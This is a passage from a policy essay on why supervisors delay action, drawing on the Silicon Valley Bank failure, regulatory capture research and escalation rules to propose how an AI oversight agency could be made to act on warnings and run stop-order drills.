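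The reviewers worked for the Federal Reserve, and in its *Preface* (2023) they acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight but less than seven weeks for the review. Their explanation also suited the new leadership, since it partly blamed policies made under the previous vice chair for supervision. A witness in the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023) offered another explanation, that examiners had spread their attention across management processes and neglected basic financial risks. The findings give him some support, since only one of the 31 was directly about interest-rate risk, and supervisors issued it four months before the bank failed.

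Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in 2023 for an outside review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. She announced its first results on 18 September 2026 (Bowman, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). The reviewers concluded that Fed staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main weaknesses (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). In October, Bowman said supervisors had known about the risks at least nine months before the bank failed (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026).

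The results are less independent of the earlier work than they may seem. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) described them as an assessment of three previous government reviews. Campbell's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026) also reported doubts about whether the probe would stay out of politics. Still, officials appointed by rival presidents agree that supervisors saw the problem and responded too slowly.

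They disagree about how to fix this. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported that Bowman is restructuring supervision. She has already limited findings to significant financial harm. That limit might have eliminated some of the 31 findings and left examiners more time for interest rates. But it also requires examiners to show more before they write a finding, and the supervisors in 2021 already thought they had too little evidence.

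An earlier memorandum might not have saved the bank. By August 2022, its securities had already lost much of their value. Firm action in 2021, before interest rates rose, would have had a much better chance.

### Sharing the company's view

Inspectors who spend years with one company can come to see its problems as the company does. This is regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees, and it can happen without bribes. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about the financial crisis. One of them said they had seen capture take hold within three weeks of starting the job.

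Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors may have been mildly affected by this. When the bank failed its own stress tests, the bank and its supervisors both called the shortfall operational, although it broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. The Federal Reserve found no evidence of unethical behaviour.

Better evidence comes from American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. An AI agency should still restrict inspectors from moving to jobs at AI companies, but rotating inspectors and having outsiders repeat some of their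 work would probably do more good.

Who pays inspectors can also affect what they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories cut their pollution. This result supports the common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI supervisors.

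### Dependence on political goodwill

An agency head needs a budget, staff and usually the president's support, so a decision that angers the White House can harm the agency far more than the case is worth. The US government's AI testing centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is already in a weak position.

Two former officials who did not want to be named told the Associated Press that the White House had asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). The centre is part of the Commerce Department and has no permanent leader. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems,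 and in August members of Congress began asking why.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made.

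This has some merit, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous model needs to reach someone with the power to act, and the centre might gain influence and money. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to suit the technology industry. No one has shown that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing.

Closeness to the White House would not necessarily make the centre reluctant to act, since the same administration acted very quickly against Anthropic in June. The greater danger may be that officials move fast against companies that are out of favour and slowly against others.

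### Pressures that would be stronger for AI

MSHA oversees thousands of mines, so its inspectors can practise on small cases, and most of their orders go unnoticed in Washington. An AI agency would oversee perhaps half a dozen companies, and any stop order would be national news. Much of the economy would also have a stake in the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Its suppliers and their investors would object to a long halt as strongly as the company would. The government is also a customer of some of the companies it would regulate.

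Rivalry with China makes the harm from stopping look even greater. Amodei has written that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. If a bank argues that an order will drive away customers, an examiner can check the figures, but an inspector can't quickly disprove a developer's claim that an order will make the country lose its lead. An agency could at least ask the company to put the claim in writing, name the rival, and estimate how many weeks of the lead would be lost.

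Expertise is also scarcer than in banking. The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. At $1 million a year per person, the figure assumed earlier for a developer's research staff, that would pay for ten people and leave nothing for computing. Officials who can't reproduce a company's test results will find it hard to contradict its engineers and will feel safer asking for another study.

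An AI agency would at least not have to fear causing a bank run, which must have weighed on FINMA.

### When holding back is right

Investigators study companies where something went wrong, so they nearly always find warnings that officials ignored. The same warnings may have been just as common at companies where nothing happened. If 20 banks had as many open findings as Silicon Valley Bank and one failed, a rule that froze all 20 would have restricted 19 banks that would have survived anyway. The Federal Reserve noted in its review that more forceful supervision may make banks stronger but can also add to their burden and hinder lending.

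Quiet pressure can work well. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared similar American banks, some of which received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district. Those banks held less risky loans and did better in downturns, while growing and earning about as much as the others. A count of formal orders would not show these effects.

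Such counts are a poor measure anyway, because an agency that issues no orders may be neglecting its job or may have persuaded every company to fix its problems early. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting decisions that changed after someone challenged them, before anyone needed to stop anything. For an AI inspector, that might include a release that the company postponed after a question about its test results.

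An agency can always say its quiet work is succeeding. FINMA's 382 points would have looked like energetic supervision in 2021. A better test of supervision is whether the same kind of fault keeps coming back, as it did at Credit Suisse and Upper Big Branch. Holding back is sensible while a company is repairing a fault on schedule, but much harder to defend when the official is waiting for more evidence and cannot say what evidence, or by when.

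### Making it harder to do nothing

In August 2023, the FDIC told bank examiners to consider escalating any serious finding that was repeated or still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who thinks escalation is unnecessary must explain why in writing to regional managers, who can disagree. The Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024) noted that the FDIC planned to require escalation in such cases.

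It is too early to know whether the FDIC's rule has made banks safer, but the older cases suggest that the rule addresses a real weakness. The NRC, for example, did not write down its full reasons for the Davis-Besse compromise until about a year later. But written reasons can become formulaic, so an official who decides to wait should also have to state what result would change the decision.

Deadlines would clearly have led to earlier action at Silicon Valley Bank. Under Federal Reserve policy, the August 2022 downgrade created a presumption that an informal enforcement action would follow, but the policy set no date. With a 60-day deadline, the bank would have received its memorandum by 16 October, almost five months before it failed. A rule requiring supervisors to escalate serious findings after 180 days would have applied to the six cash-management findings on 1 May 2022.

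GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt clear, measurable criteria for escalation. Federal Reserve officials replied that their procedures deliberately leave room for judgement, and that fixed criteria could leave too little of it when new risks appear. That is a fair concern, and a deadline could allow for it by requiring a decision instead of a particular penalty. A second GAO report, *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), added that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for how a bank's board and managers should control risk, which may also have delayed action.

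If a deadline runs from a written finding, an examiner can avoid it by never writing the finding. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners noticed weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but at first raised them only as advice or in conversation. The deadline should therefore run from an observable event, such as a failed stress test or a gap in an AI developer's logs. It also has to start early enough, which it does not under prompt corrective action.

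Giving inspectors a direct line to the head of the agency would help when leaders do not know about a problem, as seems to have happened with the FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes, but not when they know and are reluctant to act. On 1 December 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors told senior officials in a memorandum that clients had moved out $49 billion that year. In mid-February 2023, more than three weeks before the bank failed, a briefing for the Federal Reserve's Board named it as an example of a large firm with significant risks. Inspectors who can write to the head of the agency should therefore also have a right to a dated reply, within 24 hours if they recommend a halt and within a week otherwise.

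Publication has the best evidence behind it, although the evidence concerns companies rather than regulators. Matthew Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's press releases about employers that received large penalties, and estimated that one release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Publishing referrals should put similar pressure on the agency, because journalists and legislators could ask what happened to each one.

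The Federal Reserve released its confidential papers on Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed, too late to help. An AI agency could publish every referral, and the reply from the agency's leaders, after six months, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. The statute should require this, because the US centre was able to stop publishing without giving a reason.

Drills are the cheapest remedy and the least tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. Silicon Valley Bank is also a warning against skipping drills. The bank did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it struggled to raise cash in its last days. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved it but could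 have made the failure more orderly.

For the fictional developer, a drill might begin at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, when the inspector telephones the agency's duty officer and reports that someone has switched off the logs. The officer reads the file, decides and sends an order, and the company's engineers carry it out while an observer times each step. An exercise on paper would show whether the telephone numbers work, but not whether anyone is willing to interrupt real work. The agency should therefore stop a real training job now and then and pay the company for the lost time. At $1.90 per chip-hour, stopping a 500-chip job for an hour would cost $950.
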